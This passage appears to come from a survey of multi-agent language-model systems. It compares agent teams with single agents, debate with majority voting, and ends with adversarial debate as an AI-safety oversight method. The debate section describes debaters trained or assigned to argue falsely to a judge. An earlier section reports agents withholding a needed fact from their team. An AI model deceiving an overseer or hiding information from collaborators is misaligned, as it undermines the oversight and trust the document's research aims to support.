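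Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The centralised figure is apparently lower because an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final output. Both figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, rather than how much more often teams fail. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

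Kim and colleagues also matched compute fairly loosely. They matched the maximum number of iterations and the average reasoning tokens, but the centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average and the single agents took 7.2. If anything, the extra turns favour the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains slightly less convincing.

### The 45% threshold

The best-known result from this study is a rule of thumb. Once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to hurt. The number comes from a regression that predicts success from 20 terms, of which two matter here. Let P be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted effect of adding agents is then proportional to

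0.040 − 0.236 × P

This is zero when P is about 0.17, or roughly 45% on the original scale. Adding agents should help below that point, but above it the overhead of coordination outweighs the small improvement still possible.

The second coefficient is reasonably well estimated, but the first is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. If the second is held fixed, varying the first across this interval moves the crossing point from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The table also has exceptions. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost heavily on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%.

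The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), makes a more cautious claim. Its abstract calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" and reports that the rule was right in 15 of 16 validation configurations (94%).

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) point out that each of those 16 checks used only 20 tasks, and that the term behind the threshold is no longer significant after the stricter statistical correction that Kim and colleagues themselves applied. They then tested the rule in a new setting, where an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and has to follow a written policy. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that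 made all the changes, and a policy advisor.

Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of a model with a type of business, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points across the 12 pairings in the main analysis. The single agent was clearly below 45% in only two pairings. The rule predicts a gain for the team in those two, but the team lost by 13 points in one and 22 in the other.

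The team's token limit was four times the amount that was enough for three-quarters of the single agent's conversations. The team still ran out of tokens in some conversations, and these accounted for 74% of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two low-scoring pairings, the team matched the single agent in one, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used, and stayed 10 points behind in the other.

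However, this team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator planned the database changes without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. Only a quarter of its orders went through exactly as written. Showing it the descriptions raised this to 72% in a very small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with that change. The results are good evidence against applying the 45% rule to customer service without testing it there, but weaker evidence against customer-service teams in general, since a better-designed team might do much better.

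### Two results that seem to conflict

Two studies from 2026 have seemingly opposite results on whether teams outperform single agents given equal compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a building's architect. Each system had the same number of thinking tokens (tokens for intermediate reasoning). The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across models and datasets, compared with 38.0% for a debating team and 37.6% for a team that split the question into successive steps.

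Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A result called the data processing inequality guarantees that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that a text carries about the answer. A summary can lose information about Y but can't add any, so an ideal reader of the full context makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages.

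In practice, models miss facts in long or cluttered contexts, so a message that picks out the relevant fact can help even though it contains less information than the full context. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams become competitive with a single agent as that agent uses its context less effectively.

AgentRadio's benchmark looks like just such a case. It consists of 124 questions about 11 large codebases, each of which can take an agent hundreds of commands to answer. A grader checks every answer against a list of facts, and a question counts as solved only if the answer gets all of them right. These are the results with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

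| Configuration | Solved | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| Best of six runs by one agent | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents, divided work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| The same, with negotiation and review | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| The same, with messages during work | 62.1% | $19.45 |

The full team cost about 10% more than the six single runs combined and solved 62.1% of the questions, compared with 37.9% for the best of those runs, a ratio of 1.64. That would be a very large Γ, but the baseline is weak. Each of the six runs had only one agent's budget, so none could work through a question more thoroughly than the original. Ren and colleagues then kept the best complete run, not the best answer to each question, which mostly favors a lucky run. Scores vary considerably between runs. On a subset of 30 questions, three runs by the same single agent scored 40.0%, 30.0% and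 36.7%. In the baseline that Fan and colleagues describe, one agent would spend the whole $17.76 on each question, perhaps by writing several drafts, checking them against the code and merging them. That agent could score well above 37.9%.

The evidence for the last step in the table is stronger. When agents could communicate while working, with the same protocol and model, the team solved 15 questions it had missed before and missed 2 it had solved before. The gain was similar with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results support letting agents communicate as they work, but they don't settle how the team compares with a single agent given a large budget.

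So the studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Tran and Kiela's questions are short enough for one agent to keep track of everything, while AgentRadio's involve more material than one agent handles well. No one has yet tested a single agent with a full budget and good note-keeping on the codebase questions. Until someone does, a team seems a reasonable choice for work of that size, but a poor one for a question that fits comfortably in a single context.

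### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues annotated about 1,600 logs from seven frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped under specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. Specification failures come from how the designers set up the task and the roles. Misalignment covers agents that ignore one another, withhold useful information or don't ask when an instruction is unclear. In a verification failure, the agents stop too early or approve a wrong result.

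A single job can involve more than one of these failures. In one AgentRadio question, five of the sixteen required facts depended on records that the software keeps only if someone switches on a logging option. When the agents couldn't message each other during work, one tried the option with the wrong setting and gave up without telling anyone. Another found the correct setting but never suggested it. Keeping this information from the team is misalignment, and it violates Cohen and Levesque's duty to report. The team then unanimously approved the statement that no such records existed, which is a failure of verification. When the agents could message each other during work, one switched the option on and shared the records, and the score rose from 11 of 16 to 16 of 16.

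Better communication can't supply a fact that no agent has worked out. In another question, four of the nine facts were negative, for example that a menu does *not* select an item automatically. No agent in either version worked out any of these four, so both teams got five of nine.

Agents have similar trouble with ordinary coding. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone. Cemri and colleagues' categories help explain such results, but researchers can't tell from a log whether a single agent would have avoided the mistake, so they still need the single-agent baseline.

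### When an equal budget is the wrong comparison

Equal total computation is arguably an unfair standard for teams of agents in three situations, and the consequences differ in each.

A team can finish a job sooner than a single agent even when it uses more agent time in total. If a job has four independent parts that take ten minutes each, one agent needs 40 minutes. A team whose orchestrator spends five minutes dividing the job and five combining the results finishes in 20, but uses 50 minutes of agent time. The team's Γ at equal tokens might be below 1, yet it would still be the right choice for someone with a deadline in half an hour. When speed matters, the comparison should match elapsed time instead of tokens, which Fan and colleagues' definition allows because the resource can depend on the bottleneck. The single agent should then also be free to run several attempts in parallel.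 A team gains no time on a job like PlanCraft's, where each step has to wait for the one before.

Agents can divide up work that exceeds one context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. Using a simplified model, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* that without this limit, one aggregator that reads everything does at least as well as any hierarchy. When the limit applies, a hierarchy can do better because each agent reads only a few messages. Whether it does depends on how much information the messages lose and how often agents make the same mistake.

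When agents run on the same model, shared mistakes can greatly reduce the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the group is right 64.8% of the time. If they all give the same verdict in half the cases and are independent in the rest, the group is right only 62.4% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' model, a hierarchy of agents beats a single agent with the same budget only if adding agents improves performance faster than giving a single agent more computation. They checked this in synthetic simulations, not with actual language models.

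Teams can work through more text than fits in one agent's context window. This is a good reason to use them, but it is still fair to compare a team with a single agent on an equal budget. A single agent can also handle more text than fits in its window by writing notes, clearing its context and continuing from the notes. It then loses information between stretches of work, much as a team loses it between agents. On very long work, a team should be compared with an agent that has this kind of memory and the same total budget.

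The objection to comparing a team with a single agent holds when information is split between parties. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) concerns agents that have different information, permissions and tools. If a hospital and an insurer each have an agent, and neither may see the other's files, a single agent that reads both sets of files can't replace them. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't apply either, because neither agent's context contains the information behind the other's messages. A single agent with access to all the files can still serve as an upper limit, and a team that reaches 90% of its performance (a Γ of 0.9) may be doing very well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* uses a similar standard when it reports performance as a share of the optimum.

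The exception doesn't apply when designers split up the information themselves. Yang and Shi's orchestrator planned without the tool descriptions, but nothing about airlines or telephone companies required this. A single agent with the policy and all the company's tools could do the same job, so it was the right comparison for that team.

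## Debate that ends in a vote or consensus

Researchers usually call it a debate when all members of a team work on the same question, reading and answering one another. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate, so they had to write one before choosing which studies to include.

### What counts as a debate

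Their definition has three criteria, each of which excludes something that resembles debate:

- Two or more agents hold a discussion. This excludes self-reflection, where a single agent criticises and revises its own answer.
- The agents can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes one-way feedback, such as a tester that sends error reports to a coder and never gets a reply.
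- The agents discuss the same task. This excludes teams whose members do separate subtasks and only pass on their results.

Solo Performance Prompting fails the first criterion because its several personas are inside one model, and MetaGPT's pipeline mostly fails the third. Du's system and MAD both pass, so these criteria don't separate aggregated from adversarial debate. Telling those two kinds of debate apart requires looking at how the exchange is supposed to end, which differs across three influential papers from 2023.

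Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, want the agents to reach a common final answer. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, do not ask their evaluators to agree. The system takes a majority vote if the task is to choose between two responses, or an average if the task is to give a score. The paper that introduced MAD, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), lets the judge end the debate and extract the solution. (Many later papers use "MAD" for any multi-agent debate. Here it means only this system.)

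The difference between consensus and voting matters when agents keep disagreeing. If five agents split three to two, a majority vote settles the question, but a procedure that aims at consensus has not finished. Chan and colleagues had a good reason not to require agreement, since people also disagree about the quality of a text. On their set of 80 open-ended questions, individual human annotators matched the human majority only 71.7% of the time on average.

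Majority voting is now the most common way to settle a debate. Motger and colleagues found it in 46.4% of the 151 debate designs they examined. They think researchers adopted both voting and the practice of showing each agent every other agent's full answer by convention rather than after comparing the alternatives.

### The procedure

Let x be the question, and let yᵢ(t) be agent i's answer after round t. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, formalise the usual procedure roughly like this:

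1. Each of N agents answers x alone, which gives the starting answers y₁(0), …, y_N(0).
2. In round t, agent i reads Rᵢ(t), the answers from round t − 1 of all the agents it can see, including its own.
3. Agent i writes a new answer, yᵢ(t) = D(x, Rᵢ(t)). Here D is one call to the model, with the question and those answers in the prompt.
4. After T rounds, a voting rule V returns the most frequent answer, V(y₁(T), …, y_N(T)).

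If T = 0, this is a plain majority vote. The topology determines what goes into Rᵢ(t). Each agent reads all the agents' answers in a fully connected debate, but only a few in a sparse one.

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents solving a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent starts with a muddled equation and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answers 595, the correct total. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, and answers 560. One round later it accepts 595. In this example, exchanging reasons resolved a disagreement that a vote at the start would have left tied.

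A fixed number of rounds wastes tokens if the agents agree early. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, compared rules for stopping sooner. One rule ends the debate once more than half of the agents hold the same answer, and another waits until all of them do. A third uses entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

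Here pₖ is the share of agents that hold answer k. The debate stops when the entropy H falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents. For a question with four options, the threshold is about 0.69 for three agents and 1.25 for seven. Three agents split two to one must continue because their entropy is 0.92, which is above their threshold. Seven agents split four to three have a proportionally smaller majority and an entropy of 0.99, but they may stop because their threshold is higher.

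No stopping rule was best in every setting. With five agents on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, unanimity gave the best result for the small model Phi-4-mini and for a mixture of three models. With seven agents on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the entropy rule usually did best, though several of its leads were not statistically significant.

### The gain from voting

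Suppose that five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So the group's vote is right about 68% of the time before any agent has read another's answer. If a round of debate raises this to 70%, voting accounts for eight of the ten points gained over a single agent, and debate accounts for two. A researcher who compares the debate only with a single agent will attribute all ten points to debate.

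In ChatEval, using two agents instead of one raised agreement with human judgements from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. Chan and colleagues compared these results mainly with single-agent methods, so we can't tell how much the discussion contributed. The gain for GPT-4 also amounts to only two of the 80 questions.

Even a vote among the agents' starting answers is a lenient baseline, because one round of debate among five agents can use as many tokens as 35 independent answers, as in the earlier example. If each answer were right 60% of the time and errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 68% of the time with five answers and 89% with 35. Debate would have to improve on the five-answer vote by about 20 points to match the 35-answer vote.

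In practice, answers from the same model are far from independent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for how much the repetition costs. If any two answers have correlation ρ, then N answers are worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth 1.7 and 35 answers are worth 1.9, and no number of answers is worth more than 2. Strictly, the formula describes an average of numerical estimates, but the same thing happens in a vote. A discussion that exposes a shared mistake could in principle do better than more copies of the model.

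### Debate against majority vote

The first results favoured debate. Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate the value of arithmetic expressions with six numbers for two rounds. A single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On school mathematics the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the error margins were three to four points, so debate's advantage over voting is less certain.

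Later tests were less favourable to debate. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared methods with and without debate on seven sets of questions, using GPT-3.5-turbo. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Du's method scored 64%, compared with 60% for a vote over several samples from one model. Medprompt, which doesn't use debate, scored 65%. On the clinical part of MMLU, the vote scored 78% and Du's method 73%. No method led on every set. Debate was very sensitive to its settings, and when Smit and colleagues adjusted how readily the agents agreed, one debate system overtook all the methods without debate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even when the debates used more computation.

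Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between a vote among five agents before the debate and a vote after two, three or five rounds. The table shows their averages over seven benchmarks after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. It also shows averages over six benchmarks from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the same kind of debate with four small models.

| Study | Model | Single agent | Vote without debate | Debate |
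|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Falcon3-7B | 58.3% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 63.1% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

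Debate beats a single agent in every row, but it beats the vote in only two of the six. Longer debates didn't help in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, where Qwen's average fell to 70.5% after five rounds. Debate also didn't beat the vote when they tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, where the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%.

Voting's higher average for Qwen2.5-7B comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where the model scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

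The arithmetic result is also the reverse of what Du and colleagues found with ChatGPT. One plausible reason is that the two models made different kinds of errors. Voting barely helped ChatGPT, which suggests that its copies often made the same mistakes, which discussion might expose. Qwen's single agents were right 81% of the time and their vote 99%, so their wrong answers must have varied. Voting had already removed nearly all of these errors, so debate could do little except lower accuracy.

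Debate beats voting in some other cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents personas such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. Debate with personas did badly on school mathematics, where a team that included a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after two rounds of debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that debate tends to help more on harder material. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama3.1-8B scored 29.0% with voting and 31.6% with debate, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.5% with voting and 33.9% with debate. Both gains are small, and the second could easily be chance.

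Some recent studies still compare debate mainly with a single agent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that Du's form of debate beats single-agent prompting on most datasets, while adversarial forms often do worse than single-agent prompting. This helps in choosing between kinds of debate, but the advantage over one agent may come from aggregating several answers. Bilgin and colleagues found that debate beat a single agent on MMLU but lost on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, where GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% in a three-agent debate settled by the agents' votes or stated confidence. Their agents speak in turn, so later agents have read the earlier agents' answers even in the first round, and the experiment includes no independent vote for comparison.

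### Why beliefs may not improve on average

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it read that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answer correctly. When each agent adds those three right answers and two wrong ones to its weights, they become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, all five may be right, which raises every agent's belief in the right answer to 11/15, or 73%, or only two may be right, which lowers it to 8/15, or 53%. The expected belief across all possible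 outcomes is still exactly 60%.

A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. If pᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gives to the right answer after round t, Choi and colleagues prove that

E[pᵢ(t) | weights after round t − 1] = pᵢ(t − 1)

The theorem is about each agent's belief, so the accuracy of the vote can still change. In this example, a calculation over all the possible counts shows that the majority's chance of being right falls slightly, from 68.3% before the debate to 67.5% after one round. The agents have all added the same evidence to their weights, which makes them more likely to be wrong together. This may also explain Qwen's result on arithmetic, where the vote after the debate was no better than a typical single agent.

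The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the agents that agent i reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as agent i. This holds if all agents start out the same and all read one another. The second, more important assumption is that agents only count answers. A carefully proved answer and a careless guess each add 1 to the weight, and an agent never rechecks its own work.

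That second assumption rules out the influence of one agent's reasoning on another, which debate is supposed to provide. The first agent in the treasure problem found its mistake by responding to the second agent's reasoning, with no majority to follow. So the theorem shows that reading and counting answers is not enough, and that something has to make right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. It leaves open whether language models can learn from argument.

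Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of the five agents after each round and found that it stayed roughly flat, as the martingale model predicts. Du and colleagues describe debates in which every agent starts out wrong and the group still reaches the right answer. Such cases don't contradict the model, because losses of accuracy in other debates can offset these gains.

### Making right answers more persuasive

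Choi and colleagues first tested a rule that locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. No real system could use this rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The result only shows how much a debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer.

They then used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one version, an agent that agrees with the previous round's majority keeps its answer. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both versions raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76%. But the original vote scored 76.9%, so these rules mostly prevented the debate from lowering that score.

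Zhu and colleagues propose two changes that work at different stages. The first makes the starting answers more diverse by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that started with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. The debate is still a martingale, because the agents update in the same way as before.

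Selecting for diversity can also reduce the share of right answers. Suppose seven of the ten samples are right and the other three are wrong in three different ways. The system then picks all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share drops from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed as one with fewer. That seems reasonable for a hard question, where the right answer may be rare, but less so for an easy one.

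Their second change does break the martingale. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers count for more. For example, if the right answer starts with a weight of 6 and the wrong one with 4, the belief in the right answer is 60%. If three agents then give the right answer, each adding 0.8, and two give the wrong one, each adding 0.5, the weights become 8.4 and 5, and the belief rises to 63%. The expected belief in the right answer now tends to increase from round to round, which makes the process a *submartingale*. This works only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other agents report.

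Together, the two changes beat the majority vote for both models in all eight columns of the results. On GPQA, Llama3.1-8B rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. On the full MMLU, the gains were half a point or less. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the authors trained the debating agents but do not report a majority vote among the trained models, so some of the improvement may have come from the training itself.

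Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term to the model for what an agent concludes from examining the arguments. In the running example, if each agent adds five units of its own weight after reading the others and puts four of them on the right answer, the average round produces weights of 13 and 7, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. They train models to make this judgement by showing them two of their own conflicting solutions and rewarding a correct final answer, and report that this training improves debate on mathematical problems.

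Their analysis also suggests why long debates give disappointing results. As the weights accumulate, each new round changes them less, so the guaranteed improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. As the agents read more of the same text, their answers also become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. Results can therefore improve for a round or two and then get worse.

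Nguyen and colleagues instead change what the agents read. After each round, a separate model looks at all the answers and passes on those that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Each agent also sees the last vote and a measure of how certain the other answers were. This method had a higher average score than both plain debate and the majority vote for all four models tested. Llama3.1-8B scored 71.1%, compared with 68.9% for plain debate and 68.5% for the vote. The method takes far more computation than a vote among the starting answers, so the fair comparison would be with a vote among more answers.

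### How a correct minority disappears

An agent conforms when it moves its answer toward its peers' answer because they hold it, whatever reasons they offer. The debate procedure encourages this by showing each agent its peers' answers and asking for an updated one. It also shows the majority answer more often, so if two agents say A and one says B, two-thirds of the solutions each agent reads support A, even if the second solution for A only repeats the first. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were fairly "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

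Following the majority can be sensible for an individual agent. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the group is right 68% of the time, and the agent can't check the arguments, it should usually switch to the majority's answer. But once every agent has done so, the next vote adds no new information, and if the majority was wrong, no agent still holds the correct answer.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, describe a harmful form of conformity called *blind conformity*, in which a minority gives up its own reasoning to match the majority. They argue that a common remedy, passing on only answers that a model states with confidence or finds highly predictable, can make the problem worse. A model can be confident and wrong, and predictability measures how natural a text looks rather than whether it is correct. The filter may therefore remove a hesitant correct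 answer and leave several fluent wrong ones. Their system learns which peers each agent should read, and they report better accuracy with fewer tokens.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents told to seek consensus filter out useful disagreement and settle on an answer too early. They instead instructed agents to help one another with informative and truthful messages, which worked better than earlier forms of debate on tasks such as finding errors.

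A vote can also reject a correct answer that one agent still gives after the debate. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated each of 1,754 questions for two rounds, and the final vote was right 74.3% of the time. The agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. Recognising every such case would raise accuracy to 84.3%. On the remaining 15.7% of questions, all three final answers were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

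These ten points do not measure conformity, because the 175 dissenters are the agents that did not give in. If an agent started with the right answer and then joined a wrong majority, its question is counted among those with no right answer at the end. The full loss from conformity could therefore be larger or smaller than ten points. Measuring it would require comparing each agent's first answer with its last.

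Recognising the correct dissenters is hard because most dissenters are wrong. He and colleagues trained a small classifier on features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new evidence. When the classifier overturned a majority in favour of the minority, it was right 81.2% of the time, so every hundred reversals corrected about 62 more answers than they made wrong. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for each dataset using the same predictions that they then evaluated. A language model that read the debates and decided whether to overturn the majority did worse than always keeping the majority's answer. He and colleagues suspect that it missed the same errors as the debaters.

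### More recent models

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than current ones. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions. These questions have no correct answer, so the study measures whether agents change their positions, not whether debate makes them more accurate.

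The agents' last choice was the same as their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the mixture of models. The agreement they expressed was much less stable. They reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in at least 70.7% of replies when the prompt asked them to seek common ground, but in at most 19.3% when it asked them to challenge that speaker. The agreement or disagreement expressed in a transcript is therefore poor evidence of whether agents have been persuaded or really hold different positions.

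In Choi and colleagues' model, agents like these would start with very large weights. An agent that starts with 600 on one side and 400 on the other would change little after seeing five more answers. Such a debate would do little harm through conformity, but it would also do little good, since the final vote would nearly always match the first. Agents may change their answers more on a mathematical problem, where a peer can point to a specific error, which isn't possible with Qian's questions.

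*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) compared the accuracy of a single round of voting with that of five rounds of debate, using frontier models. The vote took only three model calls. It scored 94.4% on MMLU and the debate 93.8%, and both scored 99.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With at most 200 questions in each test, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. Debate isn't worth the extra model calls on questions this easy. But a score of 99% leaves only about two mistakes to correct, so the result is weak evidence about the harder problems on which debate has looked most promising.

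## Debate between opponents before a judge

In an adversarial debate, a judge who knows less than the debaters chooses the answer, whereas in an aggregated debate the answer comes from the debaters. Each debater is rewarded for persuading the judge. If the judge picks the first debater with probability p, their rewards are p and 1 − p, so the game is zero-sum.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that people approve of. If an answer has a flaw that nobody spots, the training rewards the flaw too. In the debate game, an opponent has a reason to point the flaw out. The game works like this:

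1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. Each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning, usually by playing against a copy of itself.

The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards an agent can simply answer the question.

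Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument instead of fully comparing the two places. If both debaters argue as well as they can, the outcome shows who was right at the start. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that Bob's answer beat hers.

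The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the shared lake example from the first section, if one debater says that each of the five fishers can safely take 12 tonnes a month, the other can reply that a total catch of 60 tonnes leaves 40, which doubles to only 80. A judge who could not have worked out the right answer (10 tonnes each) can still check that calculation.

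Irving and colleagues also compare debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks. With one adviser, the judge can accept any claim q for which some piece of evidence x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent, the evidence has to survive every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

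Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 97 are below 512 and 76 are above. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. After ten splits they disagree about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number instead of about a thousand.

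### What the claim assumes

The judge has to recognise and accept the decisive point. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, in which case the judge could reject a true rebuttal. They also assume that training finds good strategies and stays with them. That assumption could fail, because an agent might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest opponents, and then start losing to them.

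The prime-counting example also assumes that Bob knows which half of the range contains the error. The theorem guarantees this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models lack.

The 2018 experiment avoided most of these difficulties. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them had to lie about which digit it was. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, it picked the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. The lying program had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. Without this rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

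Random pixels are a weak baseline, since an honest program choosing all six pixels by itself might have helped the judge as much as the debate did. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a newer version of the experiment that also compares debate with a single adviser.

### A different use for disagreement

In an aggregated debate, no agent gains when another is wrong. Disagreement is a sign that someone has made a mistake, and ideally the agents correct one another until they agree, so an agent should change its answer when it reads a better one. In an adversarial debate, a debater benefits from the opponent's mistakes and loses if it switches to the opponent's answer, even when that answer is better. The debaters have to keep disagreeing until they reach a point that the judge can check.

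The two kinds also need different measures. Most experiments on adversarial debate assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters are then right exactly half the time, whatever they say, and a vote between them always ties. What can improve is the judge's accuracy. (In the original game, nobody has to lie, and both agents may give the same answer.)

Researchers compare the answers a judge gives after a debate with the answers the same judge gives alone, or with those of a judge who hears a single adviser, a setup called *consultancy*. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, which in the usual setup is wrong half the time, and the judge can often ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when both consultant and judge were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

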